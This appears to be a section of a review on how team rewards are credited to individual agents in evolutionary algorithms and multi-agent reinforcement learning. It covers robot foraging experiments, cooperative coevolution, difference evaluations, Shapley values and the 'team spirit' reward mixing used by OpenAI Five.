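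### From scores to copies

The formula for the edge compares scores, but an algorithm also needs a rule for turning scores into copies. It might copy agents in proportion to their scores, copy only the best fifth, or hold tournaments in which it draws a few agents at random and copies the best. In random teams, the choice of rule affects how fast the favoured type spreads, but not which type is favoured. The contributors' scores have the same distribution as the free-riders', shifted up or down by the edge, so any rule that gives more copies to higher scores favours the same type.

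The selection rule matters more when agents tend to meet their own type. *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution* (Lichocki, Floreano and Keller, 2014) compared five rules in a prisoner's dilemma scored individually. A cooperator gives up C to raise its partner's score by B. Relatedness R is the probability that an agent is deliberately matched with its own type instead of meeting a random partner. The table gives the condition for rare cooperators to spread among defectors under four of the rules.

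| How the algorithm chooses parents | Rare cooperators spread if | With B = 3 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to score | R > C/B | R > 0.33 |
| In proportion to rank | R > 1/2 | R > 0.50 |
| At random from the best fifth | R > 1/5 | R > 0.20 |
| Best of five in a tournament | R > 1/5 | R > 0.20 |

If an algorithm copies agents in proportion to their scores, cooperation spreads when Hamilton's rule holds. In a tournament, the size of the benefit doesn't matter because only the order of the scores counts. A rare cooperator that meets another cooperator outscores almost every defector, so it wins nearly all its tournaments and, with five entrants in each, leaves about five copies. A cooperator meets another with probability R, so rare cooperators increase if 5R is above 1.

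Defectors can also invade a population of cooperators under tournaments of five if R is below 0.8, so the two types coexist when R is between 0.2 and 0.8. In simulations with 1,000 agents, Lichocki and colleagues found that higher relatedness increased cooperation under every rule, but a larger benefit increased it only when copying was proportional to score. A designer who uses tournaments therefore can't expect to increase cooperation just by raising its benefit. When teams are random (R = 0), rare cooperators don't spread under any of the five rules.

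### Four ways to evolve a team of robots

These calculations assume that an agent either contributes or doesn't. A robot also has to find objects and steer, and may have to coordinate with a partner. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested how the choice of score affects such behaviour in simulated robots. They combined two levels of selection with two kinds of team. The ten members of a homogeneous team are clones, while the members of a heterogeneous team are no more genetically alike than random members of the population.

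| | Individual selection | Team selection |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous teams | Choose two robots by their own scores, combine their genomes and clone the result ten times | Choose two teams by their total scores, combine their genomes and clone the result ten times |
| Heterogeneous teams | For each new robot, choose two parents by their own scores | For each new robot, choose two teams by their total scores and take a random member of each as a parent |

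In all four conditions, the chance of choosing a robot or team was proportional to its score. When teams were heterogeneous, team selection took single members from successful teams and put their offspring into new teams, as in the calculation for random teams. It didn't copy a successful team as a unit.

The robots moved on two wheels in an arena 50 centimetres square. A neural network with three hidden neurons turned readings from five infrared sensors and a camera into wheel speeds, and the genome encoded the network's 32 connection weights. Robots scored by pushing tokens to a strip along a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots. The three tasks differed in their tokens and rewards.

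- Individual foraging: six small tokens, each worth one point to the robot that delivered it.
- Cooperative foraging: four large tokens, each worth one point to all ten robots, whether or not they helped.
- Altruistic foraging: six small and four large tokens, with the same rewards as in the other tasks.

Waibel and colleagues evolved populations of 100 teams of ten for 300 generations, with 20 runs for each of the 12 combinations of task and condition. They scored each team by its average over ten three-minute trials, with new starting positions each time. They then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

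### When robots could forage alone

In the individual task, heterogeneous teams under individual selection did best, with scores close to the maximum. They significantly outperformed homogeneous teams under either kind of selection. Heterogeneous teams under team selection did significantly worse than all the others.

The best condition had an advantage because it tried more genomes. A population of 1,000 different robots contains ten times as many genomes as 100 teams of clones, although the clones give a more accurate score for each genome. Waibel and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 100 robots in each heterogeneous population and one trial for each homogeneous team, so that every condition had 100 genomes and tested each one ten times. The differences between the three better conditions disappeared, but heterogeneous teams under team selection still did worst.

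Waibel and colleagues attribute the poor result of team selection to good genomes being in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones. This is the noise that teammates add to a team score, and the ten trials didn't remove it because each robot had the same nine teammates in all of them. The poor result can't be due to free-riding, because the task didn't require cooperation.

### When robots needed each other

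In the cooperative task, homogeneous teams did significantly better than heterogeneous ones, and their best scores were up to 70% higher. The level of selection made no significant difference to heterogeneous teams. It hardly could have, because every delivered token gave all ten robots the same point. Each robot's score was always a tenth of its team's total, so individual selection also scored robots by their team's performance.

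Equalising the number of genomes and trials didn't close the gap between homogeneous and heterogeneous teams. Waibel and colleagues then also changed the scoring, giving five points to each of the two robots that carried a large token and none to the rest. The team's total stayed the same, but each robot's score now reflected what it had done. With this change, heterogeneous teams did better under individual selection than under team selection, but still worse than homogeneous teams.

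Waibel and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from coordination. A clone has to coordinate only with robots that behave as it does, while a member of a heterogeneous team has nine different partners and gets new ones every generation. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, but it showed that inaccurate credit didn't account for the whole gap.

The altruistic task produced the same order of scores. The table shows the results with the original settings and after the corrections. The corrections are to the number of genomes and trials in all three tasks, and also to the credit in every task except the individual one.

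| Task | Original settings | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Heterogeneous teams with individual selection did best, and with team selection worst | Heterogeneous teams with team selection did worst; no clear difference between the others |
| Cooperative | Homogeneous teams did better, whatever the level of selection | Homogeneous teams did best, then heterogeneous teams with individual selection, then those with team selection |
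| Altruistic | Homogeneous teams did better, whatever the level of selection | Homogeneous teams did best, then heterogeneous teams with individual selection, then those with team selection |

### Why the score hardly matters for clones

For homogeneous teams, the level of selection made no significant difference in any task, with or without the corrections. This is expected when the chance of being a parent is proportional to score. A genome's chance of selection is the sum of its ten copies' chances, so it is proportional to the sum of their scores, which is the team's score. If one clone earns more than another, for instance because it started near a token, selecting it still copies the genome they share.

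The results could differ if an algorithm copies only the best robots. Individual selection might then favour a genome that gives one clone a very high score and the others low ones, while team selection would favour a higher average. Waibel and colleagues tested this by selecting only the best 30%, and again found no significant difference between individual and team selection in any task.

Cloning also helps contributors in the public goods game. With five players and a pool multiplied by 3, each member of a team of contributors earns 2 and each member of a team of free-riders earns 0. A contributing genome therefore outscores a free-riding one by 2 under either individual or team scoring, five times its advantage under team scoring in random teams. Unrelated teammates no longer add noise, and the advantage remains c(r − 1) at any team size. A free-riding mutant gains nothing from others'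 contributions, because its teammates are copies of it and free-ride too.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, compared the same four conditions in a simpler model of foraging ants. In teams of 20, a small food item was worth 1 point to the ant that carried it. A large item needed two ants and gave every team member 0.8 points. An ant therefore got 0.2 points less for helping with a large item than for carrying a small one, but the team got 16 points in total. Averaged over ten runs, homogeneous teams again scored significantly higher, and the level of selection again made no significant difference to them. This supports the result in a model without the complications of steering and sensing, but it isn't independent confirmation because Floreano and Keller worked on both studies.

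### Mostly small tokens, but a similar total

In the altruistic task, heterogeneous teams under individual selection delivered most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Teams in the other three conditions, including heterogeneous teams under team selection, delivered a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. All these differences were statistically significant.

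Yet the total scores of heterogeneous teams did not differ significantly between individual and team selection (P = 0.49). Team selection avoided the bias towards small tokens, but selected inefficiently for skill. The change in strategy was clear, but its effect on the total may also have been small. A large token was worth ten points to a team, more than all six small tokens together, so if the average totals were exactly equal, team selection could have brought in at most 0.6 more large tokens per trial. With 20 runs per condition, a nonsignificant difference also doesn't prove that the totals were equal.

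A designer who looked only at the total score would therefore have missed the free-riding. The designer might also mistake a low total under team selection for free-riding, when the real problem is that the algorithm can't distinguish good members from bad ones.

Waibel and colleagues call the task altruistic because robots that didn't cooperate always scored higher than teammates that did. This is a comparison within the team, like Wilson's. It doesn't establish that helping lowered a robot's own score, which is the comparison Grafen would make. If two robots carry a large token together in the time each would need to carry a small one alone, each gets one point either way. Helping lowers a robot's score only if it takes longer, for example because the robot has to wait for a partner.

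Waibel and colleagues changed the rewards during evolution to test whether they caused the preference for small tokens. For 300 generations, heterogeneous teams evolved under individual selection, with five points for each robot that carried a large token. They came to deliver a larger proportion of large tokens than of small ones. The researchers then gave one point to every team member instead. By generation 500, the preference had reversed and the teams' total scores had fallen significantly.

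This is the study's best evidence that individual selection can destroy cooperation, because the same populations had already evolved the skills to cooperate and only the way credit was assigned changed. Robots that collected small tokens outscored their teammates and spread, even though the average individual's score fell as large tokens went undelivered. Cooperation didn't disappear completely, which Waibel and colleagues attribute to networks too simple to tell the two kinds of token apart reliably.

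Waibel and colleagues recommend homogeneous teams when the amount of cooperation a task needs is hard to judge in advance. They suggest using many teams, because homogeneous teams try fewer genomes. They advise against heterogeneous teams with team selection for cooperative tasks that don't reward specialisation. The advice is well supported for tasks like theirs, but they didn't test tasks in which members need different roles, or teams whose members are related without being clones.

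### Using both scores at once

Different roles help in hunting. Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, evolved teams of three predators to catch two prey on a grid whose opposite edges join, so the prey can't be cornered. The prey followed a fixed program and fled from the nearest predator. Predators that only chased the prey usually circled the grid without catching them. Successful teams had a blocker that waited in the prey's path while the others drove the prey towards it.

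Each predator came from its own population of 200, and the algorithm tested every candidate with ten random sets of teammates. This reduces the noise that hampered team selection in Waibel and colleagues' robots. Rollins and Schrum compared three sets of objectives over 30 runs of 300 generations:

- individual: the number of prey the predator caught and its final distance from each prey;
- team: the number of prey the team caught and the predators' average final distance from each prey;
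- both: all of these objectives.

They counted one candidate as better than another, or as dominating it, if it was at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They didn't combine the objectives into one number with a weight like τ.

With ordinary networks, team objectives alone gave significantly worse results than the other two sets of objectives, which did almost equally well. This apparent conflict with the calculation for the public goods game is probably due more to the particular objectives than to the level of selection. Rollins and Schrum suspect the team-distance objective. A blocker that waited far from the prey worsened the team's average distance, so selection pushed every predator to chase. Under individual objectives, a blocker's position didn't lower the chasers' scores.

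The hunt was also less of a social dilemma than the public goods game. When several predators were equally close, the prey chose at random which one to flee from, so a blocker had a good chance of making the catch itself, and supporting the team could raise its own score. Evolving a separate population for each place in the team wouldn't have produced this result on its own, because in a public goods game organised the same way, a free-rider would still score 0.4 more than a contributor competing for the same place with the same teammates.

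The choice of objectives mattered much less when the networks could switch between two sets of outputs. All three sets of objectives then produced teams that caught nearly all the prey, and performance had almost levelled off by generation 150. Predators typically used one set of outputs to reposition or block and the other to chase. Having only one set of outputs had therefore made the poor team objectives more harmful.

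It is less clear whether using both scores is better than using individual scores alone. In *Selection Pressures in Evolutionary Computation*, Rollins reported that using both gave the best results in a similar hunt with ten runs per condition. Rollins and Schrum used 30 runs and somewhat different objectives, and found almost no difference between the two approaches.

In a public goods game, keeping individual and team scores separate wouldn't favour either contributors or free-riders. If half of a large population contributes in teams of five, a contributor's own payoff averages 0.8 and its team's payoff averages 1.2 per member. For a free-rider, the figures are 1.2 and 0.8, so neither type dominates the other. A weighted score favours one of them unless τ is exactly at the threshold.

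## How is a team's score credited to members that evolve separately?

Rollins and Schrum evolved their predators by cooperative coevolution. Potter and De Jong introduced this method in 1994, in *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization*, to maximise mathematical functions.

1. Populations. The designer sets up one population for each role in the team. Candidates breed only within their own population.
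2. Partners. To test a candidate, the algorithm picks a partner, or collaborator, from each of the other populations.
3. Score. The team attempts the task, and the candidate receives the team's score as its fitness.
4. Selection. Each population replaces its low-scoring candidates with altered copies of its high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats.

*Large Scale Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Coevolution* (Luke, Sullivan and Abidi, 2011) gives the example of a soccer team. Attackers and goalkeepers can evolve largely independently, but goalkeepers benefit from evolving alongside defenders. If each of four roles has 100 possible behaviours, there are 100 million possible teams but only 400 behaviours, so searching role by role can save a great deal of work. Roles can sometimes emerge during evolution instead of being fixed in advance by the designer. Potter and De Jong's *Cooperative Coevolution*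 used a simple string-matching task to show that pressure to raise the whole system's fitness can cause separate parts to emerge.

Free-riding brings no advantage when every member receives the team's score, but it is still hard to tell which members earned the score. This credit assignment problem also hampered team selection in Waibel and colleagues' robots.

### Choosing partners

The algorithm can test a candidate with the best members of the other populations from the previous generation, with random members, or with several sets of partners. If it uses several sets, it has to combine the resulting scores, usually by taking the average or the maximum.

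The choice matters little when members' contributions simply add up, because the same partners then add the same amount to every candidate's score, but it matters more when the best behaviour in one role depends on what the other members do.

Luke and colleagues compared eight schemes on eight mathematical functions of 100 variables, with a million team trials in each run. Teaming each candidate with the best partners from the previous generation worked best on the two easiest functions, the sum and the median of the variables. On most of the others, the best scheme was their own, which shuffles each population and teams up the candidates in the same position, so that a single trial scores every member of the team. The trials this saves can be used for larger populations or more generations.

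They also tried testing each candidate with a second set of partners and keeping the better score, which meant halving either the number of generations or the population size. With many populations, this often helped on the harder functions, but rarely by much.

### The climbing game

The climbing game shows how partners can mislead selection even when both members benefit from the same result. A member of one population sets the row of a table, a member of the other sets the column, and both receive the number in that cell.

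| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best score is 11, from row 1 and column 1. But if the columns are equally common at the start and the algorithm averages over random partners, row 1 has the lowest fitness and row 3 the highest. The columns average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so the other population moves towards column 3, which scores only 5 with row 3.

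The populations may not stay there, because row 2 would score 6 with column 3. If mutation keeps columns 1 and 2 at more than 4% of their population each, the occasional score of −30 keeps row 2's average below row 3's. With less mutation, the row population can move to row 2 and then the column population to column 2, for a score of 7. Evolution then stops, because the score would be −30 if either population alone switched to row 1 or column 1.

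Testing each candidate with the current best partner doesn't reliably solve the problem. If that partner is column 3, the best row is row 2. The best column for row 2 is column 2, so the pair is again stuck at 7. The populations find 11 only if row 1 or column 1 is chosen as the partner early on.

Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, call this tendency relative overgeneralisation. Selection favours candidates that do fairly well with many partners over candidates that do very well with the right one. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, concluded that these algorithms are generally unsuitable for finding the best solution to a fixed problem. Whether the tendency is a fault depends on what the designer needs. Row 3 never scores below zero, so it would be a sensible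 choice for an agent that must work with unfamiliar partners.

### Judging a candidate by its best partnership

One remedy is to test each candidate with several partners and keep only its maximum score. The table gives each row's expected maximum when partners are chosen at random and the three columns are equally common.

| Partners per candidate | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
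| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 6.72 | 4.34 |

With three partners, row 1 has the highest expected fitness in its population and column 1 has the highest in the other (6.63, against 5.52 for column 3), and both populations move towards the best result. In *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008) call agents "lenient" if they forgive low scores caused by mismatched partners.

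Leniency requires more trials, and it works quickly here only because a third of the columns are the right partner for row 1. If only one partner in 100 were right, a candidate would need 69 random partners for an even chance of meeting the right one. When scores also depend on luck, keeping the maximum favours candidates that had one lucky trial.

A designer can also save useful partners in an archive. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) describes a partner as informative if adding it to the archive changes how the candidates rank. Column 1 is informative because row 1 has the highest maximum when column 1 is in the archive. Luke and colleagues thought the small gain from second trials cast some doubt on the need for complex archives.

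Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003), in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, proposed biasing fitness towards the result a candidate would get with its ideal partner. In the version they analysed in 2004, fitness is:

(1 − δ) × score with actual partners + δ × score with the ideal partner

The weight δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a member's score with its ideal partner counts. In the climbing game, rows 1, 2 and 3 score 11, 7 and 5 with their ideal partners. If the other term is the average score with random partners, row 1 leads its population when δ is above 0.57, and column 1 leads its population when δ is above 0.67. At δ = 1, the actual partners no longer affect the score, so each population evolves independently.

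The 2004 experiments used a surface with a broad peak of height 50 and a narrow one of height 150. Panait and colleagues gave the algorithm each candidate's true ideal partner, but the effect of a given δ still depended heavily on the problem. They proposed a less sensitive, stochastic form of the bias. In most applications, the designer doesn't know the ideal partner and would have to estimate it, for example from earlier partnerships. A bad estimate could make a strong bias harmful.

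### Subtracting what the team would have done anyway

In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer look for a separate score for each agent that is both aligned with the team's score and learnable. A score is aligned if, with the teammates' behaviour fixed, the agent raises it exactly when it raises the team's score. It is learnable if it depends mainly on the agent's own behaviour. The team's score is aligned by definition, but in a large team it is hard to learn from.

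Let G(a, t) be the team's score when an agent does a and its teammates do t. We can derive a score that meets both requirements in three steps.

1. Subtract from G any quantity B(t) that depends only on the teammates. If the agent switches from a to a′, its score changes by [G(a′, t) − B(t)] − [G(a, t) − B(t)]. B(t) cancels, leaving G(a′, t) − G(a, t), the change in the team's score. The new score is therefore aligned whatever B is.
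2. To make the score learnable, choose a B that removes as much of the teammates' effect as possible. A natural choice is the team's score with the agent absent, or with some fixed default d in place of its behaviour.
3. The agent's credit is then D = G(a, t) − G(d, t).

The difference evaluation credits each member with the team's total payoff minus what that total would be if the member had taken a default action. In a public goods game where each contribution is 1, the pool is multiplied by 3 and the default is not contributing, a contributor's credit is always 2 and a free-rider's is always 0. Unlike a team average, this credit contains no noise from teammates, however large the team is.

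The cancellation is complete in the public goods game because contributions are additive. When contributions are not additive, an agent's credit still depends on its teammates. Alignment is a comparison of two behaviours with the same teammates, but an algorithm often tests rival candidates in different teams. A less useful candidate may then get more credit because its teammates left more for it to do.

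Difference evaluations also don't prevent relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game, using a default row means subtracting the same amount from every row's score in a given column. With row 3 as the default, the rows' averages become −8, −7.33 and 0, so row 3 still has the highest average.

### Rovers observing the same targets

Agogino and Tumer tested the idea on simulated planetary rovers that observe targets scattered over a plane. An observation is worth the target's value divided by the square of the rover's distance from it, with a minimum distance so that the worth can't grow without limit. Only the closest observation of each target counts towards the team's score.

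Suppose three rovers observe two targets, A and B, and their observations have the values below.

| | Observation of A | Observation of B | Sum of own observations | Team score | Difference evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 50 | 2 | 52 | 70 | 25 |
| Rover 2 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 70 | 0 |
| Rover 3 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 70 | 16 |

The team scores 50 for A and 20 for B. Without rover 1, the best observation of A would be rover 2's, so the team would lose 25. Without rover 3, the best observation of B would be worth 4, so the team would lose 16. Without rover 2, the team would lose nothing.

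If each rover's fitness is the sum of its own observations, rover 2 scores higher than rover 3 even though it adds nothing to the team score. It could score higher still by moving closer to rover 1. If fitness is the team score, all three rovers get the same credit. Under the difference evaluation, rover 2 can gain only by improving on the best observation of a target.

In the experiments, each rover had its own population of ten neural networks, which turned readings from eight sensors into movements. Agogino and Tumer compared the three kinds of score in three settings: ten rovers with fixed targets, ten rovers with targets that lost value each time a rover observed them, and 30 rovers with 30 targets that changed position in every trial. The difference evaluation gave the best results in all three.

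With fixed targets, rovers scored by their own observations quickly learned to approach targets and at first did better than rovers scored by the team's result. They then stopped improving, and the rovers with the team score slowly overtook them. In the crowded third setting, scoring rovers by their own observations worked especially badly, probably because it led them to valuable targets that other rovers were already observing.

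Agogino and Tumer report an advantage of up to 600% over team scoring, but a gap that large isn't typical. In the third setting, the plotted scores for all three methods lie between roughly 1,100 and 1,450, so the gap there can't have been much more than 30%.

### Adding a hall of fame

Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, combined difference evaluations with remedies for relative overgeneralisation. One algorithm added leniency. Another kept a hall of fame of the best teams found so far and used the top team as an estimate of ideal partners. It put each candidate into that team, measured how much the team's score changed, and averaged this change with the candidate's ordinary difference evaluation.

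In the climbing game, 20 random pairs have about a 90% chance of including row 1 with column 1. Once that pair is in the hall of fame, replacing row 1 with row 3 lowers the score by 11, which counts against row 3. But if the best pair so far is row 2 with column 2, replacing row 2 with row 1 lowers the score by 37, so row 1 is penalised. The method can therefore guide the search towards a good team only after finding one by chance.

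Colby and Tumer tested teams of 10 to 100 agents on the rover problem and on a task where agents had to spread out. Difference evaluations improved performance over team scoring by up to 50%. With the hall of fame added, the improvement reached as much as 75% and averaged 48.7%. The hall of fame version's advantage grew with team size. Leniency made almost no difference when ten agents had to spread out, but it helped teams of 100.

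Part of the gain from these additions may come from extra testing. The lenient algorithm began by testing each candidate in ten teams per generation, and the hall of fame requires another evaluation of every member. The published curves compare algorithms by generation, so they don't adjust for these extra evaluations. Extra testing doesn't explain the gain from using difference evaluations alone in the rover problem, because the simulator can calculate them from distances it has already recorded.

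The spreading task is also a less direct test of the difference evaluation, so the rover results are better evidence for it. Removing any agent from the spreading task leaves the others more room, so Colby and Tumer gave the missing agent a default distance instead. As printed, their formula sets an agent's fitness in this task to the team's score after that replacement, without subtracting it from the actual score.

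### Costs and missing credit

The rover calculation takes little compute because the designer knows the formula for the team's score. If the only way to find the score without a particular member is to run the task again, a team of 100 needs 101 runs instead of one. Using recorded distances avoids the reruns but assumes that the other rovers would have followed the same paths. Since rovers sense one another, they might have moved differently if one had been absent.

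Outside a simulator, the score's formula may be unknown, or an agent may see only its surroundings. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues instead use a local estimate of the team's score, so the credit can be only as accurate as that estimate.

Even an accurate difference evaluation can be zero for a member whose contribution the team needs. Suppose a target is worth 10 points, but only if two rovers observe it together. A rover that arrives alone adds nothing to the team's score, so it gets no credit for doing half of what was needed. Each rover gets 10 points of credit once both are there, but selection doesn't favor either one going there first.

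Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If rover 2 in the table moves as close to A as rover 1, removing either one does not change the team's score, so both get zero credit, although the team would lose most of its score for A if both left. Colby and Tumer later derived conditions under which difference evaluations make agents more likely to choose the best actions.

Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020), in *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, studied tasks that required several rovers to act at once. They trained a model, called a fitness critic, to predict fitness from the situations an agent met and the actions it took. The critic gave each action its own estimate, whereas the team's result was a single number for the whole trial. On these tasks, teams with fitness critics learned effectively and the other coevolved teams did not learn at all.

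### Combining evolution with reinforcement learning

A fitness critic brings evolution closer to reinforcement learning, which uses the rewards of individual steps. *EvoRL* (2025) describes an early combination of the two that Khadka and Tumer introduced in 2018 for single agents. A reinforcement learner trains alongside an evolving population, and both store their experience in a shared memory, so the learner can train on situations that the evolving agents have explored.

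*Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version for teams. Each candidate in the population is a complete team with a separate policy for every member. Evolution ranks the teams by total team reward. At the same time, a policy-gradient method trains each agent on its own local reward, adjusting the weights of the agent's network in the direction that should increase that reward.

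Selecting complete teams avoids relative overgeneralisation in the climbing game, because row 1 and column 1 score 11 together and the algorithm copies them together. It also removes the need to divide credit among the members. But the algorithm also copies weak members of good teams, so the method relies on local training to improve individual members, and the designer has to find local rewards that lead towards the team's goal.

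Recent research in reinforcement learning has returned to the case where members succeed only together. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team's reward as a sum of parts, each of which requires a particular subset of agents to cooperate. For the target that needs two rovers, the subset would contain two agents. An agent can belong to several subsets of different sizes at once. A team of ten contains 45 pairs and 120 trios, so evaluating each subset separately would quickly require a lot of computation.

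The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, also handles these cases. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when members join the team one at a time, taken over every possible order. If two rovers must act together to earn 10 points, whichever joins second adds all 10, so each gets 5. If two rovers have equally good observations worth 50, whichever joins first adds all 50, so each gets 25. Calculating the value exactly requires the score of every possible subset of the team, and a team of ten has 1,024 subsets, including the empty one.

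*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to interpret agents' credit, but derives that credit from pairwise comparisons. Large multimodal models, which process images as well as text, judge which of two agents contributed more. The method combines these judgements into contribution scores, which it uses to adjust the agents' rewards. It doesn't have to rerun the task without each agent, but its accuracy depends on how well the models judge contributions.

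Teams of language models face the same problem when their members have different roles. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys systems that train such members together, including MARFT and Stronger-MAS, which divide a shared team reward among the roles. Another, WaltzRL, trains one agent to hold a conversation and a second to criticise its responses. It rewards the critic only when a suggestion improves the first agent's next response. This resembles a difference evaluation with the unrevised response as the default. The unrevised response already exists, so the system can compare it with the revised one without running the conversation again.

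## How large a share of team reward stops a learning agent from free-riding?

A simpler approach than dividing credit by difference evaluations or Shapley values is to give every agent a fixed mixture of its own reward and the team's. If agent i earns ρᵢ and the team average is ρ̄, the agent learns from:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

This formula is the same as the one for mixed fitness, but here it changes what an agent learns during its lifetime, not which agents the algorithm copies. When there is only one team, selection by team score can't favour contributors. A learner compares its own possible actions, so the threshold for the public goods game (0.5 with five players and a pool multiplied by 3) still applies to it.

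### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

The public goods game has a single threshold because contributing always lowers an agent's own payoff by the same amount. In other games, the loss depends on what the partner does. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

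- If the partner defects, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5. The average is 2.5, so the agent's mixed reward is 2.5τ. Defecting gives both players 1. Cooperating is better if 2.5τ > 1, or τ > 0.4.
- If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives both players 3. Defecting gives the agent 5 and the partner 0, for a mixed reward of 5(1 − τ) + 2.5τ, or 5 − 2.5τ. Cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − 2.5τ, or τ > 0.8.

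| τ | Cooperate with a defector | Defect against a defector | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

When the share of team reward is between 0.4 and 0.8, an agent does better by doing the opposite of what its partner does. Two learners that keep meeting can settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and the other always defects. Together they earn 5, close to the 6 that two cooperators earn and far above the 2 that two defectors earn, but all of it goes to the defector.

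In a large population with random partners, cooperating and free-riding earn the same average reward when a fraction 2.5τ − 1 of agents cooperates. This fraction is zero at τ = 0.4, a half at 0.6 and one at 0.8, so raising τ within this range makes free-riding rarer without eliminating it.

### OpenAI Five's team spirit

The best-known system to use such a mixture is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues call τ "team spirit" in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 over ten months of training, during which the system beat the world champions.

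In a second run, called Rerun, OpenAI kept team spirit at 0.3 for 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. The plan was to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level before that happened.

Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to maximise the team's success, which corresponds to τ = 1. They started with a lower τ because shared rewards obscure the effect of each hero's own actions, and clearer feedback helps each hero learn basic skills such as fighting.

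Smaller experiments support this for early training. On the skill scale they used, random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. Agents with a team spirit of 0 were the fastest to reach levels below 125, while agents with 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but the experiments didn't test this.

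These results concern the speed of learning more than free-riding. Even at a team spirit of 0, every hero received the full reward for a win or a destroyed tower, while rewards for gold and experience went to the hero that earned them. The heroes therefore shared many incentives even without reward mixing.

All five heroes also used copies of one network. Cloning removes the advantage of free-riding when agents evolve by selection, but not here, because the network learns from each hero's actions using that hero's own reward. If a hero earns reward by taking gold that an ally needs more, learning makes all five heroes more likely to do the same.

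Sharing rewards can make them less noisy. An item called the Divine Rapier falls to the ground when its owner dies, and any ally or enemy can pick it up. Rerun's heroes got worse after they began to use it. Berner and colleagues suspect rewards became too variable to predict as the item changed owners. The original heroes had no such trouble, perhaps because they got the item only after team spirit had reached 1. Full sharing would remove some of the variation, since the team average doesn't depend on which ally holds the item.

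### Why full sharing can slow learning

According to Du and colleagues, individual rewards are easier to learn from but create games with many poor equilibria. A small calculation shows how the drawback of sharing rewards grows with τ.

Suppose an action, such as aiming better, affects only the agent's own reward, and all agents' rewards vary independently by the same amount. As with mixed fitness, the agent's own reward has a weight of 1 − τ + τ/n in a team of n, and each teammate's has a weight of τ/n. The number of trials an agent needs to detect the effect of its action is proportional to the variance of the mixed reward divided by the square of the effect. Compared with learning from its own reward alone, it needs this many times as many trials:

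1 + (n − 1) × [(τ/n) / (1 − τ + τ/n)]²

| τ | Team of 5 | Team of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

Most of the increase in training trials comes as τ, the team's share of reward, rises from 80% to 100%. An agent in a team of 25 needs 25 times as many trials under full sharing, but only about one and a half times as many if it keeps a fifth of its own reward. This calculation applies to individual skills. An agent's own reward doesn't reinforce actions that benefit only its teammates, so a low τ doesn't help it learn them.

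Under full sharing, an agent can also learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. An idle agent still receives its share of what its teammates earn. If it is less skilled than its teammates, its attempts to help may get in their way and lower the team's reward, so it learns to stay idle. Raising τ can't fix this, although it looks like free-riding, because τ is already 1 and the agent would gain by learning to help.

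### Self, team and everyone

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) made each agent's reward a weighted average of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. They tested all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, with eight runs of each, in a game called Cleanup. Agents score by picking apples in an orchard, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Six agents played in three teams of two.

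Agents that learned only from their own rewards did worst, as expected in a social dilemma. But sharing all rewards among all agents was not the best arrangement.

| Weight on self | Weight on team | Weight on everyone | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 306 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 250 |
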